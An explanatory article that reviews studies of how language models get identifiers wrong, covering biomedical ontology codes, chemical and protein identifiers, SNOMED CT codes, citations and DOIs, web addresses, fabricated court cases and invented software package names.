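Two of the same researchers and a colleague argue that rarity explains the failures in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025). They asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B for the codes of all 18,988 phenotype terms and 4,023 Gene Ontology terms for cell locations. They then tried to predict which answers would be right from nine features of each term and code, including length, position in the ontology and several measures of use.

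Exposure to the code was the strongest predictor of a correct answer. The length of the term and its depth in the ontology mattered little. For phenotype codes, a statistical model using all nine features ranked a correctly answered term above an incorrectly answered one about 95% of the time.

The effect is clearest for terms that have never been used in annotations. About 40% of the phenotype terms had never been used to describe a disease in the ontology's own annotations, and 54% of the Gene Ontology terms had never been used to describe a protein. The models gave the right code for only 0.3% and 0.4% of these terms, respectively. Excluding them raises GPT-4o's accuracy from 8.8% to about 15% on phenotype codes and from 17.8% to just under 40% on Gene Ontology codes, so it still got most of the codes in use wrong.

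A term can appear far more often than its code. Phenotype terms appeared in PubMed Central 30,903 times on average, and their codes 1.1 times. A doctor writing about tremor has no reason to add HP:0001337. Gene Ontology terms appeared less often, 3,962 times on average, but their codes appeared 9.9 times. Models did about twice as well on Gene Ontology codes as on phenotype codes, even though the phenotype terms were more common. This is consistent with performance depending on exposure to the code rather than familiarity with the concept.

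In work that Pericharla and colleagues cite, Bombieri and colleagues similarly found that models recalled codes from the Gene Ontology and two other schemes more accurately when the code and its term appeared together more often on the web.

All these counts only approximate exposure, because the developers of GPT-4o and Llama have not published their training data. Anyone can download both ontologies, so the training data may contain every code beside its term at least once, whatever the count in PubMed Central. Frequently used codes also tend to belong to basic, long-established terms, which could make them easier for reasons other than exposure. Still, every code compared is opaque, and accuracy varies greatly with how often a code is used, so rarity is a large part of the problem.

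### The leading-zero effect

One feature of the codes themselves predicted success. The models were more accurate on phenotype codes whose seven digits begin with 000, as in HP:0001337, even after Hier and colleagues controlled for the other eight features. About a third of phenotype codes begin this way, compared with about a sixth of Gene Ontology codes, for which the effect was negligible.

Hier and colleagues suspect that tokenization contributes to the errors. The tokenizers for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 split long numbers into groups of up to three digits, starting from the left, so HP:0001337 contains the groups 000, 133 and 7. A model that has seen thousands of phenotype codes can produce the first group almost automatically and then has only four digits left to recall.

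A model that is unsure of a code may also guess the most familiar opening, 000. This would improve its accuracy on codes that start that way and reduce it on the rest, and the effect would be smaller in the Gene Ontology, where fewer codes start with 000. In that case the model would be using what it knows about an identifier's form to compensate for not knowing what the identifier refers to.

A third possibility is that a code's age matters. Seizure, ataxia and tremor all have codes beginning with 000, and they are among the first signs anyone would include in such a list. If low numbers generally went to early terms, those codes have had longer to spread through the web, and PubMed Central counts would miss some of that exposure. Testing models that split numbers differently would help to decide between these explanations, because changing the tokenization does not change a code's age.

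### When a model knows the thing but not the identifier

ChemIDBench, by Saadi and Wang, tests how well models answer questions about 896 drug molecules when given an identifier for each. The models were better at recalling what a drug treats when given its trivial name, but better at judging whether it contains a benzene ring when given its SMILES string.

A chemistry model usually failed on SMILES strings even for molecules it appeared to recognise. Saadi and Wang tested recognition by showing the model a SMILES string and two names, and asking which name was right. The model chose correctly in three separate trials for 576 molecules. For those molecules, it correctly said what the drug treats 42.7% of the time when given the name and 4.0% when given the SMILES string. For the 62 molecules whose names it could write out from the SMILES string alone, the figures were 40.3% and 3.2%.

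The model therefore had the fact and could connect the string to the name, but did not combine the two. Adding the correct name to the SMILES string closed 92–99% of the gap across six models. When the prompt paired one molecule's SMILES string with another molecule's name, the chemistry model identified the molecule by the wrong name 85.5% of the time, yet it answered the benzene question correctly for the molecule in the SMILES string 95.3% of the time.

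Saadi and Wang then ran a question using the drug's name, copied the model's internal state at the last token, and inserted it into a run of the same question using the SMILES string. At the most effective layer, this closed between 76% and 138% of the gap in the probability of the right answer. A figure above 100% means that the right answer became more probable than with the name. A state copied from a run with a different molecule made the right answer less likely. These results show that the models contained the fact but failed to retrieve it from the SMILES string.

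Identifiers can fail without being opaque, as SMILES strings do, which are far from opaque. Texts about what aspirin treats use its name and rarely its SMILES string, so models get little training in linking the string to the medical fact. Models were also instructed to give only the answer. A model that can reason at length might write down the name first and then use it.

Saadi and Wang repeated the experiment with opaque identifiers. The protein database UniProt gives each protein an accession, such as P04637. Five models scored 0.0% at naming the gene from the accession, in tests of between 1,000 and 16,388 proteins. Four of them could name the gene from the protein's full name 52–67% of the time. When asked where in the cell the protein works, the five models scored 0–24% from the accession. Always giving the most common location would have scored 27–29%.

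The accession study also did not match exposure, so its results are weaker evidence for an effect of opacity than they appear. Gene symbols and protein names are common in the literature, whereas accessions appear mainly in databases and methods sections. The study also asked models what a given identifier refers to, the direction in which GPT-4o had scored close to zero on phenotype codes. It did not measure how often the models could write the right accession for a named protein.

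Models can also fail on identifiers that can be derived by rule. *SpecMol* (2025) tested general models on converting SMILES strings into systematic names, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash produced a name for the right structure at most 6% of the time. The rules for such names are published, but applying them takes many steps. OPSIN, a conventional program that converts names into structures, gets 98% right by following rules its programmers wrote. A low score alone doesn't show whether a model failed because the string was compositional and the computation was hard, or because the code was opaque and there was nothing to compute.

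### More recent models and clinical codes

The biomedical comparisons used models from 2024. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent ones, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, though newer models have since replaced them. The models assigned codes from SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary of clinical terms, to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. In most tests, they had to produce the codes from memory. In one, they chose from candidates looked up in the vocabulary and almost never gave a nonexistent code.

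When the models worked from memory and the researchers had marked the phrases in advance, Opus 4.6 gave the expected code 45% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 39% and GPT-5.2 30%. Between 14% and 19% of the codes did not exist in the US edition of SNOMED CT. The remaining 41–56% existed but differed from the expected code. Some of these mismatches may be reasonable alternatives, because much of the answer key came from a rival system that Born and colleagues' employer sells. The answer key does not affect the count of nonexistent codes.

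These scores are much higher than GPT-4o's 8.8% on phenotype codes, but the tasks differ too much to show that the models improved. Discharge summaries repeat common conditions many times, while the phenotype test gave every obscure term the same weight as a common one like tremor. Repetition also affects the error rate. When each distinct code was counted once, 34% to 53% of the codes did not exist.

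SNOMED CT codes end in a check digit, and nearly all the nonexistent codes failed the check. Made-up digits should pass one time in ten, but only about 1% of the nonexistent codes from Opus 4.6 did. Many may have been real codes with one digit wrong, since a good check digit catches almost every such error. Alternatively, most well-formed codes in the relevant range may be in use, so an invented code that passed by chance would usually have belonged to another concept and counted as existing. Under either explanation, the models had learned what the codes look like but not how to calculate the last digit.

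In this study, the researchers counted how often each concept occurred in 100,000 discharge summaries and found almost no relation between that count and the rate of nonexistent codes (a correlation of −0.04). This result is compatible with the case for rarity, because the researchers counted concepts, and doctors do not write SNOMED CT codes into their notes. The phrases that most often led to invented codes were standard blood test abbreviations that are extremely common in hospital records, such as MCV for the average volume of red blood cells. As with tremor, a model can handle such a concept very well even if its code was not in its training data.

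GPT-5.2's errors on these phrases support the same interpretation. It often gave codes from LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests, although the instructions asked for SNOMED CT. Some were correct LOINC codes, such as 787-2 for MCV, so in those cases the model had apparently learned an opaque code for the test, but from the vocabulary that laboratories normally use.

### Chemical registry numbers

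None of these studies asked a model for a CAS number. ChemIDBench left them out, and its results for SMILES strings do not apply to CAS numbers, which do not encode a compound's structure. Conclusions about CAS numbers therefore rest on what is known about models' exposure to them.

That exposure is very uneven. CAS makes nearly 500,000 substances openly searchable, fewer than one in 400 of those in its registry. The terms of its registry services forbid customers to put content from those services into a language model (CAS, 2024). Numbers for ordinary chemicals are widely printed elsewhere, so these limits will matter most for obscure substances. If rarity is the main cause of errors, a model should give the correct number for caffeine and fail on most of the registry. If opacity adds to the difficulty, the model should also do worse on CAS numbers than on trivial names that appear just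 as often. Testing the second prediction requires controlling for exposure.

### Separating opacity from exposure

Researchers could run such a test with invented proteins, because these would not appear in any model's training data. They could make up several thousand proteins with plausible names and give each one an identifier of a randomly chosen type. Some would get random digits. Others would get a short symbol built from the name, in the way that SOD1 comes from superoxide dismutase 1. The rest would get a symbol in the same style but built from a different protein's name, so that it looked familiar but gave no information about the protein it belonged to.

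Each name would appear with its identifier a set number of times in the training text, such as 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256, with the number chosen at random for each protein. This breaks the usual link between how well known a protein is and how often its code is printed. The identifiers should also have the same number of tokens, and the experiment should be repeated with a different way of splitting numbers into tokens, since the leading-zero effect suggests that tokenization matters. Ideally the pairs would be included in a model's original training as well as in a later fine-tuning run, because fine-tuning depends heavily on what the model has already partly learned.

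If rarity alone explains the errors, accuracy should rise with the number of appearances at the same rate for all three types. If opacity also matters, random digits should need more appearances than matching symbols to reach the same accuracy. In that case, if mismatched symbols were as hard as random digits, the advantage of real gene symbols would lie in their resemblance to the name. If they were as easy as matching symbols, it would lie in familiar combinations of letters. Accuracy on proteins whose identifiers never appeared in training would show how often a model can derive an identifier it has not seen.

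The existing results suggest that matching symbols would do better than opaque codes. They should take less storage, and gene symbols were the only identifiers on which fine-tuning clearly improved unseen pairs. It is unknown whether an opaque code would need a few extra appearances or a few hundred to do as well. That number would determine how much of the gap between 98.7% and 8.5% on the same genes is due to opacity.

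An easier version would use real identifiers and match them by frequency. It would need gene symbols that hardly anyone uses and ontology codes that appear hundreds of times. In the samples used by Pericharla and colleagues, the frequencies of the two types barely overlap. Even the seven gene symbols that their fine-tuned model still got wrong had about 1,069 mentions each on average, while the five Gene Ontology codes that the model got right before fine-tuning had about 88. HGNC has approved some 25,000 symbols for genes that do not code for proteins, and many of those symbols are probably rare enough to provide a match. But these genes often have less descriptive names, so a researcher would have to check that the rare symbols still resemble the names they stand for.

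## Invented DOIs, web addresses and court cases

References to scholarly papers allow a rougher comparison between opaque and meaningful strings, because each reference contains both. A model can use a paper's subject to compose a plausible title and pick a fitting journal, but it can't infer the DOI or page numbers that way. Volume numbers fall in between. Many journals publish one volume a year, so the volume can often be worked out from the journal and the year.

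All the parts of a reference belong to the same paper, so differences in their error rates can't arise because some papers are better known than others. They can still arise from how often each part appears in the training data, because a title often appears without its DOI.

In *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers*, Zuccon, Koopman and Shaik (2023) asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, 160 farming questions and requested evidence for its answers. Of the 450 references it gave, 385 did not exist. Many of these named a real journal, with a volume and issue that matched the stated year. The page ranges fell within the volume but often did not match the start or end of any article. Web addresses tended to have the right domain, such as a government department's, but most led to no page. Most of those that worked were Wikipedia addresses, which can be formed directly from an article's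 title.

### Errors within a reference

In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on three mental disorders. They checked all 176 references by hand, scoring each part of a reference separately. Thirty-five references were to papers that do not exist. The other 141 were to real papers, but 64 of these references contained at least one error, most often in the DOI.

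Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with web search on. They gave each model the titles and first authors of 931 papers and asked for a BibTeX entry for each, a structured record that reference software can read. The set included highly cited papers, rarely cited papers, and papers from 2025 and 2026.

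| Field | Linardon and colleagues: wrong | Rao and Callison-Burch: wrong or missing | Highly cited papers only | New papers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal or conference | 15.2% | 12.4% | 2.6% | 33.0% |
| Year | 23.4% | 11.7% | 1.3% | 33.0% |
| Volume | 30.0% | 16.7% | 10.2% | 42.8% |
| Issue | 27.9% | 28.0% | 25.9% | 40.7% |
| Pages | 29.8% | 22.5% | 6.8% | 58.6% |
| DOI | 37.8% | 24.5% | 10.0% | 47.8% |

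The table leaves out titles and authors because neither study tests them fairly. Linardon and colleagues counted a paper as real only if its title and authors closely matched the reference, and Rao and Callison-Burch supplied the title and first author in the request.

Errors are more common in the arbitrary fields, and the journal and year have the lowest error rates in every column. GPT-4o got the volume wrong as often as the page numbers, which is puzzling because it could often have worked out the volume from the journal and year. It may have tried to recall the number instead.

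How well known a paper is affects the error rate at least as much as which part of the citation the model is giving. GPT-4o got 27% of DOIs wrong for papers on major depression, which has a very large literature, and 65% for papers on body dysmorphic disorder, which has a small one. Its error rate for journal names rose by a similar proportion, from 11% to 34%.

Many of the failures in the newer study were omissions. The three models left the DOI out of 16.0% of entries and got it wrong in about 8.5%. A missing DOI is inconvenient but doesn't send a reader to the wrong paper. The models left the issue number out of 24.9% of entries and got it wrong in about 3%.

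Boudourides (2026), in *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, found that a smaller model without search also tended to leave out DOIs. He gave gpt-4.1-mini the authors, title and year of 50 papers about COVID-19 and asked for other details, including the DOI. The model left the DOI blank for 38 papers, and all 12 DOIs it supplied were wrong. It gave the right publication type for 35 papers, but there are only a few types to choose from.

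In an older result from *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems*, ChatGPT-4 gave the correct DOI 37.8% of the time and a correct citation 34.8% of the time. Because a citation has several parts that can be wrong, the higher figure for DOIs doesn't show that they are easier to get right than titles or journal names.

Models often cite the right paper with the wrong identifier. Of the 1,372 flawed entries that Rao and Callison-Burch found, 895 had only one or two bad fields. The model had clearly copied three or more fields from other sources in just 14. *PaperAsk (2025)*, a test of how well chatbots find papers, asked for up to ten known papers at once. When asked for ten, the chatbots gave made-up arXiv identifiers that belonged to other papers in 35% of responses. Anyone could have found the requested papers by searching for their titles.

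Invented papers can also have real DOIs. GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 of the nonexistent papers in the mental health reviews, and 21 of those DOIs led to unrelated articles. Checking only whether the DOIs existed would not have caught those 21. Many publishers number their articles in sequence, so a made-up number in the usual range will often belong to a real article.

### Why measured rates differ

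Published estimates of the share of references that language models invent range from about one in ten to nearly all. Part of this range comes from differences between the models tested, all since replaced, but much of it comes from how researchers count invented references.

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected 69,557 references from ten models without web search. Software looked for each reference in three databases of scholarly papers and scored the best match out of 100, with 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and year. Naser counted everything below 80 as hallucinated. By that rule, hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

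Many of these references were real papers with mistakes in the title, authors or year. About 58% of those that Naser counted as hallucinated scored between 65 and 79. He had another model search the web for 75 references in that range, and it found that 71 were real papers. Lowering the cutoff to 65 reduces the hallucination rate for Haiku 4.5 from 56.8% to 22.8%, and for all ten models together from 41.7% to 17.4%. The lower rates are closer to the rate of invented papers. Neither set of rates reflects errors in the DOI, because the DOI did not affect the score.

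In Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, far fewer of the doubtful references proved to be real. The study scored matches on a similar scale but used three labels: existing for scores of at least 0.85, fabricated for those below 0.60, and unresolved for those in between. The researchers checked 35 unresolved references by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real. They could not determine whether the other 15 were real.

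The two scales measure the similarity of titles differently. Naser divided the number of words that two titles share by the number of different words across both, so replacing one word in a ten-word title lowers the score by about 18 points. Zhao and colleagues' measure can give a full score when one title contains all the words of the other, which raises the scores of invented titles made of common terms. Naser also used a model to check the doubtful references, so his figure of 71 out of 75 is less reliable than a check by hand.

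Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, checked 375,440 references from 13 models by title alone. They counted a reference as invalid unless its title was more than 90% similar to one they could find. Only 0.4% of references from published papers failed this test, so false alarms should be rare. However, a reference with a real title and an invented DOI would pass.

| Study | Web search | What counted as an error | Range across models |
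|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | No | No sufficiently similar title found | 14.2–94.9% of references |
| Zhao and colleagues, plain request | No | Match score below 0.85 | 61.9–93.2% of references |
| Naser, strict cutoff | No | Match score below 80 | 11.4–56.8% of references |
| Naser, looser cutoff | No | Match score below 65 | 9.3–23.8% of references |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Yes | Any field wrong or missing | 46.4–53.9% of references |
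| Rao and colleagues | Yes | Address fails and has no archived copy | 3.0–13.3% of web addresses |

Databases also miss some real papers, so it helps to run human references through the same software for comparison. *Citing Less Critically (2026)* did this with 1,746 papers, masking their citations for models to fill in. Between 39.5% and 81.9% of the models' references matched a database record, while the human references matched at a high rate.

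The wording of the request can change the result more than the choice of model does. Zhao and colleagues asked four models for references to support 144 claims, under five sets of instructions. With a plain request, software could confirm 38.1% of Claude Sonnet's references and 23.5% of GPT-4o's. When the instructions limited references to a range of recent years, these figures fell to 11.9% and 1.9%. No more than 2.6% of any model's references were outside the permitted years. A model can satisfy such a rule by writing a suitable year, whether or not it can produce a real reference from that year.

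Asking for a broader survey with eight references raised Claude Sonnet's share of confirmed references to 47.5% but lowered the share for Qwen 2.5 14B, a smaller model, from 9.0% to 2.0%. Telling models not to claim access to their training documents made them leave out more DOIs, so some references went from confirmed to unresolved. With all three constraints together, the software could confirm only 0.5% of GPT-4o's references, but the model still supplied more than seven per answer.

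Naser also found more errors in all ten models when he asked for "recent" references than when he asked for "seminal" ones. He reports error rates of 74.1% and 55.0%, respectively. Both exceed the overall rate of 41.7%, which is impossible if the rates cover the same references, so only the direction of the difference is safe to use. When he asked the same questions without requesting references, the models gave none in 3,030 responses.

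Rates also vary by field. In Naser's study, they ranged from 26.6% in language processing and AI to 50.1% in structural engineering, which publishes more of its work behind paywalls. Within psychiatry, Linardon and colleagues found that 6% of references were invented for major depression and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. These differences are consistent with models inventing more references where they have seen less of the literature.

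Web search reduces outright invention but does not guarantee an accurate reference. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, only 1.8% of fields contained values with no identifiable source, yet 50.9% of entries were entirely correct. The models ran searches for more than 97% of the new papers but got only 65% of those papers' fields right. Gemini got 83.4% right, GPT-5 56.9% and Claude 54.7%. The companies' interfaces don't show whether a model copied a field from a page it found or wrote it from memory after searching.

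### Dead links and invented links

A web address can fail because the page no longer exists or because it never did. Rao and colleagues distinguished these cases in answers from ten models and research agents to DRBench, a set of 100 research questions. They requested every address and recorded a failure if the server did not respond or returned an error other than 403, which often means that a site blocks automated visitors. They classified failed addresses with a copy in the Wayback Machine as dead links and the rest as hallucinated.

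The share of invented addresses ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Google's research agent, which was based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Research agents search and read in many steps before writing a long report. The two agents in the study together invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight models that used simpler search. But Google's agent wrote nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5% of its own, so the study does not show that research agents in general are worse than models with simpler search.

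Dead links are a sign that a system found its addresses on the web, perhaps through an out-of-date index. Four of the OpenAI models had no dead links, because none of their failed addresses had an archived copy. This suggests that they wrote addresses without taking them from search results. The evidence is thin, because each model produced only about 20 to 35 failed addresses.

Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, which is doubtful because their test counts a real page as invented if the archive never saved it. Few of the addresses excluded for returning 403 errors can be invented, since a check with a real browser found that 99.7% of those pages were live. However, the test counts any working address as a success, even if it leads to a page on another subject.

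In a larger test, three models answered questions from 32 academic and professional fields and gave 168,021 web addresses. About 8% of the addresses failed, including both dead and invented links. The failure rate was 5.4% in business and 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate differed more between fields, at 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

The researchers then tested whether models could correct their own links. They built a small program, urlhealth, that requests an address, checks the archive and classifies the address as live, dead, probably hallucinated or unknown. Three models used it while answering 435 of the same questions, and could replace bad addresses and check again. The share of addresses that the program classed as dead or hallucinated fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude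 Sonnet 4.5.

Some of this improvement may have come from giving fewer links. GPT-5.1 averaged 46.4 addresses per question in the larger test and 11.1 when it had the program. The status of 10% to 20% of addresses remained unknown, often because a site blocked automated visits or required payment. In a browser check of 600 such addresses, 11% were dead, which would add one or two broken links per hundred.

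A model also has to act on what the program reports. In an early trial, the smaller gpt-5-nano kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged, in one case through 14 rounds of correction. About 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers still did not work.

### Invented cases in court

The first widely known penalty for invented citations came in 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*. Judge Castel sanctioned two lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's online database of such decisions, lists at least six nonexistent cases in that filing, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the court and the opposing lawyers questioned the cases, the two lawyers at first stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

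Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains the database. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) estimated the total at 712 at the end of December 2025, so it roughly tripled in less than ten months. A separate British list reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases in October, according to Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

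These totals are a poor measure of how often models invent cases, because Charlotin generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Filings that nobody checked are missing, and nobody knows how many filings involved AI. The growth could reflect wider use of AI, closer checking by judges and opposing lawyers, or both. As Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, often because they cannot get a lawyer.

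The total also mixes different kinds of error, though Charlotin labels fabricated and misrepresented case law separately. For example, the database records five fabricated cases in *Berg v. United Airlines* and one real case that a litigant misrepresented in *Sauls v. Pierce County*, both American decisions from 30 October 2025. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, points out that the database also covers false quotations from real cases and reliance on outdated ones.

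A misrepresented case is cited correctly but does not support the writer's claim, so the error is not in the identifier. A misdirected citation, like the one for *Rodriguez-Romero v. Garland*, leads to a different case from the one the writer meant. A reader can detect a fabricated case by looking up the citation and a misdirected citation by comparing the case names, but has to read the decision to detect a misrepresentation.

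In January 2026, the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd* told a Delaware court that their opponents' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The opposing lawyer admitted revising the brief with an AI tool without checking its citations, and filed a corrected version the next day. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

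Legal research tools that retrieve real decisions should invent fewer cases, but a model can still misread what it retrieves. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. It also describes a new state court rule that covers both problems by requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

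## Invented package names and API calls

A developer usually installs someone else's code with a short command, such as "pip install scikit-learn" for Python. The installer looks up that exact name on PyPI, then downloads and installs the package registered under it. npm works the same way for JavaScript. The installation fails if nobody has registered the name, but if an attacker has registered it, the developer gets the attacker's code.

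Invented package names should be easier to count than invented references, because looking a name up in a registry settles whether it exists. But the names are hard to find because programs rarely contain them. A program that uses the scikit-learn package loads it with the line "import sklearn", which names a *module* (a unit of code inside the package) rather than the package. Other import lines load modules such as math and json from the *standard library*, which is installed with the language.

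Researchers collect package names by reading the install commands or import lines in a model's answer, or by asking the model which packages its code requires. They then report either the share of names that match no real package or the share of answers that contain at least one such name. Both measures treat a real package as correct, even if it doesn't do what the developer needs.

### The 2024 baseline

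*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic count of invented package names, and it won a distinguished paper award at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. Half of the coding requests were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A Llama 2 model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers tested 16 models in Python and 14 of them in JavaScript. Each of the 30 tests produced 19,200 code samples, for a total of 576,000.

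Install commands appeared in only about 7% of the output, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code required and, separately, which packages would help with the original request. They checked every name against lists of the packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

The models gave 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist, including 205,474 different invented names. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for the 13 open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, at 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript. CodeLlama 7B had the highest, at 26.12% and 35.71%. All 14 models tested in both languages did worse in JavaScript. Models that named a wider range of packages tended to invent more names.

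The extra questions may have raised the rates, because their instructions required an answer that began with a package name, so a model could not reply that its code needed none. The install commands that models wrote unprompted provide a partial check. In Python, 3.8% to 5.6% of the names in the GPT models' install commands did not exist, close to their overall rates. Twelve of the 13 open models had lower rates in their install commands than overall. Asking these open models for a list may have led them to invent names, or they may have written unprompted install commands mainly for packages whose names they usually got right.

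Many invented names reappear when someone repeats the request, which makes them more useful to an attacker. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 requests that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name appeared all ten times, and in 39% it never reappeared. Different models mostly invented different names, and 81% of the names were each invented by only one model.

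Chance explains only some of the invented names. *Temperature* is a setting that controls how readily the software picks less probable tokens. At the maximum temperature, GPT-3.5's rate of invented names reached 31.8% and GPT-4 Turbo's reached 8.9%. But when the software was blocked from picking the least probable tokens, rates rose by 1.16% on average. The model often gives an invented name the highest probability.

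### Attempts to reduce the errors

Spracklen and colleagues also showed four models real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek 6.7B correctly judged more than 75% of the names from their own output. CodeLlama 7B called most names valid, including the invented ones.

The researchers then tried several remedies on DeepSeek and CodeLlama. For retrieval, they built a database that paired each of 20,000 popular packages with questions it could help answer, and added the five closest matches to every request. For self-checking, the model checked the package names in its answer and, if it rejected any, tried again up to five times. For fine-tuning, they trained the models on answers from the main experiment with the invented names removed.

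| Method | DeepSeek 6.7B: invented names | CodeLlama 7B: invented names |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-checking | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Self-checking did little for CodeLlama, as one would expect from a model that classifies most names as valid. Fine-tuning brought DeepSeek's rate below that of any GPT model in the study, but it also cut DeepSeek's score on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, from 51.4% to 25.3%. CodeLlama's score fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. The training answers came from the main experiment's requests, so the models may have trained on some of the requests used to test them, and the gain on new requests could be smaller.

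Retrieval has since given mixed results. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested it on eight small open models. Retrieval lowered the average hallucination rate by 10.7 percentage points in Python but raised it by 12.7 points in JavaScript. They suspect a problem with their npm index or how they searched it.

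### Five models in 2026

In April 2026, Churilov put the same requests to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026). According to the fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist. The table compares these results with those of the 2024 commercial models. For the older models, the last column combines the names from both languages.

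| Model | Study | Python | JavaScript | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Spracklen and colleagues | 3.59% | 4.00% | 3.76% |
| GPT-4 | Spracklen and colleagues | 4.05% | 5.29% | 4.58% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Spracklen and colleagues | 5.76% | 8.65% | 6.95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Churilov | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Churilov | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Churilov | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% |
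| DeepSeek V3.2 | Churilov | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Churilov | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% |

All five models now do worse in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result. The change comes from JavaScript, where every newer model does better than every older one. In Python, all five did worse than GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4 did two years earlier.

The two studies collected names differently, though. Djire and colleagues asked for lists of packages, while Churilov took names from install commands and import lines. Import lines cause more errors in Python because a package's import name can differ from its package name, whereas JavaScript programs normally import an npm package under its own name. Churilov removed the common Python mismatches and still found a higher error rate in Python, but his list of them covers only about 1,157 module names, so some of the remaining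 errors may be correct imports of less common packages. Across the eight small models that Djire and colleagues tested, 24.7% of Python names did not exist, compared with 28.4% of JavaScript names.

Churilov suggests that Python package names follow more varied styles, which gives a model more ways to combine familiar parts into a wrong name, but nobody has tested this.

The gap between open and commercial models has closed in this group, since DeepSeek V3.2 is open and its rate falls within the commercial range. But DeepSeek V3.2 is far larger than any open model in the 2024 study. Small open models, which people can run on their own computers, still invent many names. Djire and colleagues tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, whose rates across Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust ranged from 16.1% to 47.9%. In the three model families they tested at two sizes, the larger model's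 rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower. Size therefore seems to matter more than whether a model is open.

Refusals also affect how the models compare. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented names per package mentioned but the lowest per answer, at 2.15%. It gave no usable code for 31.51% of requests, and an empty answer cannot contain an invented package. Churilov set it to its lowest reasoning level to save money, so these figures may not reflect how people normally use it.

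All five models invented 104 of the same names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of all five. But any two models shared only 17% to 34% of the names they invented between them.

The requests were public from January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make their measured rates too low. DeepSeek's service may also have switched to a different model during or soon after the test.

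### Errors in the counting

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10%, a list of 127 shared names, and 53 names that an outsider could register. Many articles still repeat these figures, but version 4 replaces the rates and the list, and withdraws the figure of 53 without giving a new estimate.

One mistake was to count module names such as sklearn as invented packages. Version 4 removes such names if they appeared only in import lines, but keeps any that a model also put in an install command, because the installer would look for exactly that name. This removed 144 to 207 mentions per model, more than any other correction.

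The earlier versions also contained errors because they checked names against lists from 2025, which lacked packages that developers had registered before the test in April 2026. For version 4, Churilov queried both registries directly on 7 and 8 November 2026. He used two lookup methods for each registry and repeated every lookup at least 12 hours later. A name counted as absent only if all four lookups failed to find it. Names registered after the model produced them still counted as invented.

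For Claude Haiku 4.5, invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the mentions removed, 189 were correct module names, 51 belonged to packages that already existed, and 44 broke the registries' naming rules. Nearly all the rest were names whose status Churilov could not determine. The stored data also gave 139 shared names rather than the 127 reported. Of those, 26 came only from correct import lines.

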